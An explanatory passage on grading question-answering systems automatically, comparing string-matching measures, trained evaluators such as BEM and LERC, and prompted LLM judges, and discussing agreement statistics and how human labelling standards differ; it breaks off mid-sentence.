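# Trained answer evaluators and prompted LLM judges for question answering

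## Grading an answer automatically: the task, the methods and the measures of agreement

Question answering (QA) is the task of replying to a question in ordinary language, and a QA benchmark is a set of questions with answers attached. A system's score on a benchmark is the share of its answers judged correct. People judge answers well, but slowly and at a cost, so researchers mostly use a program instead. For a long time that program just compared strings of characters. Two other kinds of program now do much of the grading: models trained on answers that people have already graded, and general-purpose large language models (LLMs) that receive the question and the answer in a prompt and return a verdict.

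Any such program is an evaluator, and it is easiest to think of it as a function:

$$E(q, c, R) \in \{\text{correct}, \text{incorrect}\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the candidate answer given by the system, and $R$ is the benchmark's set of one or more reference answers, often called gold answers in the literature. Some evaluators also take a passage of context, and many first compute a score between 0 and 1, then accept the candidate if its score is above a threshold. Because $R$ is a finite list, an answer can be correct without being in it.

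### Where string matching breaks down

NQ-open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, includes "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", with the reference answer "Peking". A system that answers "Jicheng" is also right, because Jicheng was the walled capital of the ancient state of Ji, on the site of the modern city. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show how the two standard string measures fail.

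Exact match (EM) accepts a candidate if and only if it is identical to one of the references, $c \in R$. Implementations usually lower-case both strings and strip punctuation and articles first. Token F1 is softer and gives partial credit for shared words. If $t(\cdot)$ splits a string into words, then

$$F_1^{\text{token}}(c, R) = \max_{a \in R} \frac{2\,|t(a) \cap t(c)|}{|t(a)| + |t(c)|}$$

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. If the reference is "Peking", the correct answer "Jicheng" gets 0 from both measures because the two have no word in common. The wrong answer "not Peking" gets a token F1 of 0.67, because it contains the reference's only word and one of its own two words appears in the reference.

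The same thing happens with real system outputs. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) list cases from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. One question asks what people commonly believe about two classes of computational problem. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The candidate "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84, although it is a different statement and the wrong answer. A looser string rule, containment, accepts any candidate that contains a reference. It accepts "Beijing was once called Peking" but still rejects "Jicheng".

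How much exact match underrates a system depends on how the system writes. Kamalloo and colleagues had people grade answers to 301 NQ-open questions. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that tended to reply in long statements, was given no example answers to imitate. It scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% with the human graders.

### Trained models, prompted models and entailment tests

A learned evaluator is a model trained on labelled examples of correct and incorrect candidate answers. Bulian and colleagues treat evaluation as a classification task in which the model takes the context, the question, a reference and a candidate, and predicts whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference. Equivalence is deliberately one-sided, in that the candidate must answer the question at least as well as the reference, so it can add relevant detail but can't omit any that the reference gives.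 If a question has several references, the usual procedure is to run the model once per reference and accept the candidate if the model judges it equivalent to any of them. Nothing in the strings "Peking" and "Jicheng" connects them, so a learned evaluator can get the running example right only if its training supplied the link.

An LLM judge is a general language model that is given a prompt and has had no specific training for grading. The prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues wrote for the Beijing question consists of the question, the answer "Peking", the candidate "Jicheng" and the line "Is candidate correct?" This is zero-shot prompting, which gives the model instructions but no examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of graded answers for the model to imitate. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter template that allows only one word of output,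 "correct" or "incorrect", so that a program can easily read the verdict. LLMs are attractive as judges because their weights encode a good deal of factual knowledge, possibly including what Jicheng was.

Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, holds between two statements when the truth of the first makes the second true. An evaluator can use it for grading by combining the question with each answer to form a sentence, then testing whether the reference sentence entails the candidate sentence. "Beijing was previously known as Peking" neither entails nor contradicts "Beijing was previously known as Jicheng", since a city can have had several names. Entailment can be stricter than everyday reasoning. In a test item from *Prove What You Can* (2026), the premises place Beijing in northern China and the hypothesis places it in southern China. The model under test labelled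 the hypothesis false, but the official label is "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out a city being in both. An entailment test can serve as the whole evaluator, or its result can be an input to another evaluator, where it is called an entailment feature.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test an evaluator by having people grade a sample of the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. With the human label as the standard, each answer falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects. Each measure below reduces these four counts to one number.

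Accuracy, or raw agreement, is $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$. The F1 score of an evaluator is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

This F1 score has the same form as token F1 and is easy to confuse with it, but it counts answers rather than words. It does not use true negatives (TN).

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if evaluator and human handed out their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

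$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\,TN - FP\,FN}{\sqrt{n_{\text{accepted}}\; n_{\text{rejected}}\; n_{\text{correct}}\; n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{accepted}}$ and $n_{\text{rejected}}$ are the numbers of answers that the evaluator accepts and rejects, and $n_{\text{correct}}$ and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers that the human marks correct and wrong. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can be written as the Pearson correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, as in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*. Both kappa and MCC are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing.

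The remaining measures treat the two kinds of mistake separately. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) defines the lenient error as the mean score an evaluator gives to incorrect answers, and the strict error as the mean amount by which its scores for correct answers fall below 1. For an evaluator with yes-or-no output, the lenient error is $FP/(FP+TN)$ and the strict error is $FN/(TP+FN)$. Balanced error is the average of the two.

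An evaluator that accepts all of 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, has TP = 800, FP = 200 and zeros in the other cells. Its accuracy is 80% and its F1 is 1,600/1,800, or 0.89, which would look respectable in a results table. But its kappa is 0, because an evaluator that always says "correct" and a human who says it 80% of the time would agree 80% of the time by chance, so $p_e = 0.8$, the same as the observed agreement. The MCC formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing the zeros with a tiny number and taking the limit as it approaches zero, which is also 0.

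For contrast, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports all four cells for a real LLM judge that graded answers to legal questions: 61.2% TP, 0.9% FP, 10.8% FN and 27.1% TN. The right-hand column below is calculated from those percentages.

| Measure | Accepts everything (800 of 1,000 correct) | LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.74 |
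| MCC | 0 | 0.76 |
| Strict error | 0 | 0.15 |
| Lenient error | 1 | 0.03 |
| Balanced error | 0.50 | 0.09 |

F1 barely differs between a working judge and one that never reads the answer. The error rates also show, as kappa does not, that nearly all of this judge's mistakes are wrong rejections. It tends to reject answers that are consistent with the facts but underspecified, which a human would accept.

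Kappa has problems of its own. Thakur and colleagues dropped it because $p_e$ uses each rater's own rate of saying "correct", so that a difference in leniency, which is part of what one wants to measure, partly disappears into the correction for chance. They prefer Scott's pi, which pools the two rates. For the accept-everything evaluator the pooled rate is 0.9, the expected agreement is 0.82, and pi is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. (One formula in their appendix bears the name Scott's pi but is in fact the one for kappa. When the two raters accept at similar rates the values hardly differ.)

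The more practical worry is that kappa depends on the share of correct answers. An evaluator with a strict error of 10% and a lenient error of 20% has a kappa of 0.65 when 80% of the answers are correct. If the answers come from a better system and 95% are correct, kappa falls to 0.39, although the evaluator's two error rates are unchanged. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus balanced error and does not depend on the share of correct answers.

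Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue the opposite in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, and the example illustrates their concern. The imaginary evaluator rejects 135 of 1,000 answers from the better system, but 95 of those 135 are correct, so anyone who relies on its individual rejections will be wrong most of the time. MCC reflects this by dropping from 0.66 to 0.45, while balanced error stays at 0.15. MCC is therefore probably the better choice for deciding whether to trust single verdicts on a particular mix of answers, and balanced error for comparing systems.

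### From single answers to rankings

Comparing systems is what most benchmarks are for, and there the error rates have a simple consequence. If a system's true share of correct answers is $x$, and the evaluator has strict error $s$ and lenient error $l$, the measured share is

$$y = l + (1 - s - l)\,x$$

Collot and colleagues make the same argument in slightly different notation. With $s = 0.10$ and $l = 0.20$, a true gap of ten points between two systems is measured as seven. The systems' ranking stays the same as long as $s$ and $l$ are the same for every system.

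Exact match can be much stricter with one system than with another. On the NQ-open test, it marked 45.9% of answers correct for DPR, an older system that copies short spans out of retrieved passages, and 33.9% for InstructGPT with example answers in its prompt. Kamalloo and colleagues found that human graders reversed the order, accepting 58.8% of DPR's answers and 75.8% of InstructGPT's.

Kendall's tau measures how well an evaluator preserves the order. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that evaluator and humans put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite order ($D$), and, if there are no ties, compute

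$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. In one study of 12 systems, exact match had a tau of 0.23 with human grading, so it ordered only about three in five pairs of systems as humans did. However, a method can rank systems well without grading individual answers well. Thakur and colleagues found that plain containment had a Scott's pi of only 0.64 with humans on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, yet ranked nine systems almost exactly as humans did (0.99 on Spearman's rho, a related rank correlation).

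### Why the ceiling is human agreement

All of these measures treat the human label as correct, but human graders sometimes disagree. The two annotators in the NQ-open study disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, or 13.6%, even though they could use a search engine. Most of the disputed questions were ambiguous (one asked for the corporate tax rate in Great Britain), called for a list, or had answers that change over time, such as the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. On SQuAD, Bulian and colleagues found that two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer matched 92% of the time. For the trivia questions, individual raters matched the majority vote of three on 98.5% of answers, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. An evaluator that agrees with a human grader 90% of the time is therefore doing very well on NQ-open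 but rather badly on the trivia questions.

An evaluator can agree with a human rater more often than two human raters agree with each other. If every answer has one true verdict and each rater independently misses it 7.3% of the time, two raters will agree on about 86.4% of answers, the figure in the NQ-open study. A flawless evaluator would agree with either rater on 92.7%, and with the majority vote of three on about 98%. But ambiguous questions may have no single true verdict, and an evaluator that matches one rater's labels on such questions has only matched that rater's habits. For this reason, James (2026) recommends looking at the pattern of disagreements along with the coefficient in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

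Evaluators sometimes agree with human annotators slightly more than the annotators agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets its standard for human-level grading at the average kappa between pairs of human annotators, 0.801 over 1,994 items. A few of the 54 models it tests score just above that, the highest at 0.813. The standard is lower where people agree less. On a set of questions about culture, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.418 between LLM judges and humans, not far below the 0.474 correlation between the humans themselves.

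## What human raters are asked and what their labels record

Every measure of agreement with human raters depends on the question the raters were asked. A trained evaluator learns to predict how they answered it. An LLM judge doesn't learn from the labels, but researchers use them to count its errors, so a judge that applies a different rule from the raters scores lower even if its rule is sensible. Four sets of labels are common in work on grading short answers, and each is based on a different question.

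### The answer-equivalence dataset

Bulian and colleagues showed each rater a SQuAD question, the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, the reference (as the "first answer") and a system's answer (as the "second answer"). The rater then worked through up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different from the first? A yes ends the rating.
2. Would the second answer, put in place of the first, tell the person asking at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added? A yes ends the rating here too.
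3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add information that is misleading or excessively superfluous?

A candidate counts as equivalent only if it gets a no on question 1 and a yes on question 2. Questions 3 and 4 only record what went wrong. An earlier version of question 2 simply asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, but raters were often confused about the details, so it was replaced with the current, clumsier wording. The word "equivalent" never appears in the questions because raters might have interpreted it in different ways.

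The relation is asymmetric, so swapping the two answers can change the verdict. One question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is the single word "location". A system that answers "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions" improves on the reference and gets full credit. With the roles reversed, "location" would leave out most of the explanation and fail. BEM, the classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on their labels, matched human verdicts on 89.7% of test examples, but a symmetrized version matched only 84.6%.

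Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is equivalent to the reference "secondary school teachers" when the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most, because the question already specifies teachers. The two answers would not be interchangeable if the question were about schools. Occasionally, equivalence also depends on the passage. "Queen Bees" is an acceptable substitute for "women" in a question about who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, but only because the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor. The researchers inspected 100 random examples and found that only 2–3% needed that kind of close reading.

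The dataset holds 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, none of them exact matches. For the 9,090 training examples, five models each answered the fifth of SQuAD's training questions that they had not seen. Three other systems supplied the remaining 8,565 examples, from SQuAD's development set. The 92% agreement between pairs of ratings goes with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. (Alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but also works with graded scores and with different raters on different items. By custom, researchers look for at least 0.8.)

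These agreement figures come from about 2,500 development-set examples that had more than one rating. Every training example has just one, so the noise in the training labels can't be measured directly. Raters also found 69.9% of the training candidates equivalent, against 32% to 56% of the development examples, depending on the system. This higher share could bias a classifier trained on these labels towards accepting answers.

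### MOCHA and graded scores

Two years earlier, *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) had collected grades instead of yes/no verdicts. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a passage, a question, a correct answer and a predicted answer, then scored how closely the predicted answer captured the same information as the correct one, from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("perfect"). They scored about 40,000 predicted answers from six reading-comprehension datasets, at a total cost of about $6,000.

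As in the answer-equivalence data, each training candidate got one score. Candidates in the validation and test sets got two or three scores, which Chen and colleagues averaged. Krippendorff's alpha on the validation sets ranges from 0.71 to 0.92 across the six datasets and averages 0.82.

A five-point scale can record that an answer is partly right, which a yes/no label can't, but a 3 can mean either that the answer has half the facts or that it has all of them in a garbled sentence. Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of nearly identical candidates by hand and had them scored in the same way. Where the reference is "intrusive", the answer "I would describe Taylor as intrusive" got 5, and "Would I describe Taylor as intrusive", which has the same content in a different word order, got 3. For a question about what a character hunts, with the reference "Rhinoceroses, buffalo, and elephants",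 the vague answer "Animals" got 4 out of 5. Question 2 of the answer-equivalence task would presumably reject that answer for leaving out which animals.

The candidates are also dated. Some came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and others from back-translation, which translates the reference into another language and back to produce a paraphrase. On two of the commonsense datasets, GPT-2 seldom got the answer right, so most of the perfect scores went to back-translations. A model trained on MOCHA therefore gets few examples from those two datasets of good answers that aren't rewordings of the reference.

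### EVOUNA

Both of those datasets give the rater a passage that determines whether an answer is correct. Open question answering provides no such passage, and *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the EVOUNA dataset for that case. EVOUNA contains five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions (the source of NQ-open) and 1,938 from TriviaQA, for a total of 24,790 answers. The systems are FiD, which reads retrieved passages, and four from the GPT family (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat).

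The authors labelled the answers themselves, following written guidelines. They judged whether each answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers". They also compared two annotators' labels on 500 answers from each system on each benchmark. Agreement was very high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.86 and 0.92 on Natural Questions and between 0.97 and 1.00 on TriviaQA. However, one annotator handled FiD, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, another handled GPT-4, and a third handled Bing Chat. If one of them was stricter than the others, the difference would appear in the labels as a difference between systems.

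The guidelines settle many small matters that change a score:

- If a question asks for four names, an answer with one name is wrong.
- A spelling mistake makes an answer wrong.
- "1840s" is a good enough answer to when someone first used the term "social justice", but if the question calls for an exact date, then day, month and year must all be right.
- If a direct answer comes with an explanation, only the direct answer counts.

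The last rule differs from question 4 of the answer-equivalence task, which covers misleading additions. A chatbot answer that gives the right name and then a false story about it could pass in EVOUNA and fail under Bulian and colleagues' definition.

Unusually, EVOUNA kept questions whose reference answer was well formed but false, and graded against that reference. It removed questions whose reference was malformed (one was a single open bracket) or plainly not what the question asked for. One question it kept is "was star wars a book or a movie first?", with the reference "film". The novelization went on sale about half a year before the film opened, but under EVOUNA's rules "film" is graded as correct and "book" as incorrect.

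### Agreement with the reference, or truth

Answer-equivalence ratings, MOCHA scores and EVOUNA verdicts are reference-based labels, which record how a candidate compares with the references. Kamalloo and colleagues instead collected fact-based labels, which record whether the candidate is true. They showed annotators only the question and an answer, and let them check the answer with a search engine. The annotators didn't know which system had produced the answer or whether it was one of the benchmark's own references.

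| Labels | What the rater sees | What the rater decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Question, passage, reference, candidate | Is the candidate at least as good as the reference? | Alpha 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues (MOCHA) | Question, passage, reference, candidate | How closely does it capture the same information, from 1 to 5? | Alpha 0.71–0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues (EVOUNA) | Question, references, candidate | Is the candidate correct according to the references? | Kappa 0.86–1.00 |
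| Kamalloo and colleagues | Question, candidate, search engine | Is the candidate a correct answer? | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |

The two standards usually agree, because most references are true and most true answers match one. They can disagree when a reference is wrong, out of date or too narrow. One EVOUNA question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and its references are all versions of "Cleveland", although Columbus overtook Cleveland decades ago. Feng and colleagues had annotators check the answer "Columbus" against the facts. The annotators marked it correct, but an LLM judge given only the references scored it zero.

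This can happen even when the reference is true. One question in EVOUNA is where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a novel about teenage gangs. The reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma", and ChatGPT's answer, "the East Side of town", is labeled "incorrect". The greasers live on the East Side of Tulsa, so a reader of the novel would probably accept the answer.

How often this happens depends on the benchmark. Feng and colleagues (2026) relabelled a sample from EVOUNA and found that about 30% of the answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled "correct" were wrong. Researchers still use the original labels as ground truth, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (November 2026) does when it tests its methods on EVOUNA.

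### An evaluator trained on one standard and scored on another

Suppose an evaluator reproduces EVOUNA's reference-based labels without a single mistake. Scored against the fact-based labels in that sample, it would still have a strict error of about 22% and a lenient error of about 6%. A perfect fact-checker scored against EVOUNA's labels would have the opposite problem, with a lenient error of about 30% and a strict error of about 4%. Neither has made any mistake by its own standard. (The sample contains roughly equal numbers of answers with each EVOUNA label. In EVOUNA as a whole "correct" is much the more common label, so the 22% would be lower there.)

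Real evaluators show the same pattern. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators accepted 493 of the answers that exact match rejected on NQ-open. BEM, which was trained on reference-based labels, accepted 276 of those 493. It did well when the candidate reworded a reference, but hardly better than exact match when the reference was wrong or the question was ambiguous. For instance, the reference for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche'", but the right answer is "Mestizos". An evaluator that compares a candidate's meaning with the reference's should reject "Mestizos", so better training on the same kind of label can't fix the problem.

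An evaluator can also agree less with human labels when it is trained on one reference-based standard and tested on another. Chen and colleagues trained LERC to predict MOCHA scores. Bulian and colleagues turned its output into yes/no verdicts using the cutoff that worked best on their own training data, about 2.5 out of 5. LERC then matched 80.7% of their test labels, compared with 89.7% for BEM and 82.9% for token F1 with a tuned cutoff. The difference in rating questions probably explains only part of LERC's lower agreement, since LERC was also trained on different datasets and different kinds of candidate answers.

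The prompt for an LLM judge can state the grading standard. Under the judge prompt in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search the web, the judge must not try to solve the problem again or defend any answer that differs from the reference. It must decide only whether the answer and the reference are consistent.

Judges do not always grade by the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" with "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer. They then wrote one candidate answer to agree with the original reference and another to agree with the replacement, and asked 13 judges to grade both candidates under each reference. By the reference-based standard this task is easy, because the judge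 only has to check whether the candidate matches the reference provided.

On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The worst failures came when both the reference and the candidate answer had changed, and the judge rejected candidates that plainly matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the wrong answer the judge itself would have given. So GPT-4o and similar models can follow the instruction, but tend not to when the reference conflicts with their own answer. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on NQ-open only from 37 points to 23.

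This problem seems to affect mainly older models and models that answer without reasoning first, though Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. In their results, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A Qwen model lost 49 points on the science questions, but a version that reasons before it answers lost only 14.

A judge that overrides the reference in effect moves from the reference-based standard towards the fact-based one. This lowers its agreement with labels like EVOUNA's and, if its knowledge is accurate, raises its agreement with a fact-checker's labels. But the judge may be wrong by both standards, as in EVOUNA when GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference correctly named Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

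### Questions on which raters disagree

Raters seem to disagree less once ambiguous and outdated questions are removed. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their NQ-open evaluation on CuratedTREC, an older benchmark whose makers had already removed such questions. The two annotators disagreed on 8.0% of answers there, compared with 13.6% on NQ-open. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the removal may not explain the whole difference.

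Fact-based labels also look less consistent than reference-based ones in the table above, but some of that gap is probably due to how the answers were selected rather than to the difficulty of checking facts. Feng and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which automatic graders had disagreed, and their two annotators had a kappa of 0.74 overall. On the randomly drawn answers, kappa was 0.85, close to EVOUNA's figures for Natural Questions.

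An ambiguous question can have a different right answer for each reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The only reference answer named the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The system under test took the question to be about the characters' names and replied, correctly, that the boy and girl have none. Under strict reference-based labeling, this reply must be marked wrong, but the LLM judge accepted it, against its instructions. This was the judge's only error in the 30 verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, and they found the system's answer hard to fault.

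List questions are hard to grade because the references seldom cover the whole list. NQ-open includes a request for a list of strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and its six references are far from exhaustive. Another question is a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its references omit "the United States Postal Service", a correct answer. List questions account for 20.6% of the correct answers that exact match rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, and BEM and LLM judges still had difficulty with them. Raters also need a rule for incomplete lists. Under EVOUNA's guidelines, raters reject an answer with fewer items than the question specifies, but many list questions don't specify a number.

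The correct answer to some questions depends on when they are asked. For example, two different dates in 2018 can each be correct for an NQ-open question about when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs. Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the date. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer to a question about the last Olympics only in June 2022. They suggest recording the date of each annotation and adding it to the context.

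EVOUNA's annotators dropped questions whose answers change within decades, as well as those with malformed references. This removed 590 of the 3,610 Natural Questions items but only 62 of the 2,000 TriviaQA items. The filtering partly explains the high kappas on the remaining questions, so these kappas overstate how well raters would agree on unfiltered search queries. Feng and colleagues instead let annotators mark an answer as undeterminable, for example when the question omits a necessary date, and excluded those answers from the accuracy figures.

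Separate rules for each type of question may work better than one set of rules for all questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives its LLM judge different instructions for each of three question types. For questions with a single answer, a reply of the form "X or Y" is incorrect unless both are right. A human annotator following the same guidelines agreed with the judge on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of answers for the three types. The study used only one annotator, so it didn't test whether two people would agree as closely with each other.

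## Small classifiers trained on human labels

Checking an answer against a known correct one is much easier than answering the question. Bulian and colleagues suspect this is why a small model can learn to check answers from a few thousand labels. Their classifier, BEM (short for BERT matching), is a fine-tuned copy of BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters. BERT converts text into vectors of numbers instead of generating text, and an extra layer can turn those vectors into a verdict.

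### How BEM works

BEM grades an answer in four steps:

1. It joins the candidate, the reference and the question, in that order, into one string, with a special marker at the start and separators between the parts. For the question about retiring teachers, the string contains "secondary school", then "secondary school teachers", then the question.
2. BERT processes the whole string at once, so the vector for each word depends on all the other words. The vector for "school" can reflect both the missing word "teachers" and the fact that the question already supplies it.
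3. A classification layer converts BERT's output into a probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference.
4. BEM accepts the candidate if the probability is above 0.5.

Bulian and colleagues trained the network to predict the human labels, making one pass through the 9,090 labelled examples in batches of 64. Training took less than five minutes on one of Google's TPU processors, and they didn't search for better settings.

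Bulian and colleagues tested which inputs to give BEM. On answers from XLNet, one of the three systems in their development data, a version given only the two answers matched 89.27% of the human labels. Adding the question raised this to 90.70%, and adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered it to 89.53%. These differences are small. Among the 2,448 XLNet pairs, adding the question gave about 35 more matches, and adding the passage then gave about 29 fewer. They suggest that the passage is long and mostly irrelevant, and that too few training examples depend on it for the model to learn how to use it. They chose the version with the question but not the passage, which also lets BEM run on benchmarks that have no passages.

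BEM agrees with the human labels on 89.7% of the test set, about seven points more than token F1 with a tuned cutoff. Exact match reaches 54.7% by rejecting every pair, because the dataset contains no exact matches. Token F1's best cutoff is about 0.2, and at the usual cutoff of 0.5 its agreement drops to 76.0%. Tuning BEM's cutoff adds only 0.1 points, which matters because most people who use an evaluator on a new benchmark have no labels to tune it with.

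The symmetrized version of BEM, which gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, did about five points worse. Bulian and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their one-sided definition of equivalence makes a drop likely. Under that definition, the long answer about Warsaw's flora can replace "location", but not the reverse. A symmetric evaluator has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it must get one wrong. More generally, it can't distinguish a candidate that adds information from one that leaves it out, which is often the only thing to decide when short answers have some words in common.

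BEM is more accurate at scoring whole systems than its 89.7% figure suggests, since exact matches need no classifier and some of its errors cancel out. Human raters put the accuracy of three SQuAD systems at 83.3% (BiDAF), 96.7% (XLNet) and 96.8% (LUKE). BEM gave them 84.6%, 96.0% and 97.0%, while token F1 was about two points too low for each. BEM also depends less on having many references. With one reference per question instead of up to six, the systems' scores fell by about 4 points under BEM and about 7.5 under token F1. But BEM scored LUKE one point above XLNet when the raters found them nearly equal, so even on SQuAD, the source of its training data, it can't reliably rank systems with similar accuracy.

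Bulian and colleagues also tested BEM on NQ-open, using 300 inexact answers from a system that retrieves passages and extracts a span. BEM agreed with their manual grading on 87% of these answers, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the earlier 89.7% with a sample of this size. The result shows that BEM can handle new questions, but the answers were still short spans copied from a text, like those in its training data.

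### Two forerunners: LERC and semantic answer similarity

LERC, which Chen and colleagues trained on MOCHA, is also a fine-tuned BERT-base. It takes the passage as well as the question and the two answers, and it outputs a score instead of a probability. Training minimizes the squared difference between that score and the human score from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues first pre-trained the model on multiple-choice questions, where it had to predict which of two options was right, or whether both were. This pre-training raised the average correlation with human scores on validation data from 0.726 to 0.755.

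Those figures come from training LERC on five of MOCHA's six source datasets and testing it on the sixth. LERC averaged 0.751 on the test set, against 0.676 for a BERT model trained only on general sentence similarity. Without the pre-training, a version given only the two answers scored 0.742 on validation data, and adding the question lowered the score slightly, to 0.723. So BEM's small gain from the question may not carry over to other data.

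LERC's worst mistakes include high scores for wrong answers that are closely related to the reference. For a question asking at what age a character had a bounty on his head, it gave "19" a perfect 5 when the reference was "18". It also gave "kind" 4.3 when the reference was "mean". The words in each pair are of the same type and appear in similar sentences, and these similarities are a large part of what BERT's vectors encode.

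Semantic answer similarity (SAS) needs no graded answers. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger relative of BERT, already trained on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity scores, to compare the reference and the candidate without the question. In the paper's example, the reference for the number of plant species in the Amazon is "40,000" and the system's answer is "tens of thousands". Token F1 is 0 because the two share no words, while SAS gives 0.55 and the human judgment was 0.5.

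On SQuAD pairs with no words in common, SAS had a correlation of 0.56 with human judgment, not far below the 0.61 between two annotators. But both answers in each SQuAD pair were reference answers written by different people, so the test barely measured whether SAS could tell right answers from wrong ones. The NQ-open pairs included real system outputs, and for the 3,118 of 3,658 pairs with no shared words, the correlation was 0.31. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) found that SAS did worse on these NQ-open pairs than a trained version of BERTScore, which compares two answers word by word using a language model's vectors. Neither did well on names, which is a serious weakness because many factual answers are names.

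### PEDANTS: rules from trivia contests

Trivia contests have had to grade answers consistently for decades, because contestants complain when the judges don't. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PANDA (Pedantic ANswer-correctness Determination and Adjudication)*, adapted the rules of the quiz organization NAQT and the television show *Jeopardy!* for grading machines, and trained a very small classifier on examples of them. They later renamed the classifier PEDANTS, and an earlier version appears in *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024). There are seven rules, here with examples from the guidelines:

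| Rule | Question | Reference | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-known aliases are acceptable | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | Correct |
| 2. Numbers and dates must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16-20 feet | 18 feet | Incorrect |
| 3. Less detail is fine if the essential information is there | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | Correct |
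| 4. More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | Correct |
| 5. Similar wording isn't enough; the meaning must be right | What flattens Aron's hand and wrist? | A boulder | A rock | Incorrect |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate answers are wrong | Which came first, the first Super Bowl or the formation of the Premier League? | First Super Bowl | Formation of the Premier League | Incorrect |
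| 7. A correct answer missing from the references is acceptable | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Correct |

The giraffe and Morales answers show why a cutoff on token F1 can't apply these rules. "18 feet" has two words, and one of them is in the two-word reference. Precision (the share of the candidate's words found in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words found in the candidate) are both 1/2, so token F1 is 0.5. "August 3, 2009" has three words, of which one is in the reference, and that one is the whole reference. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, which again gives

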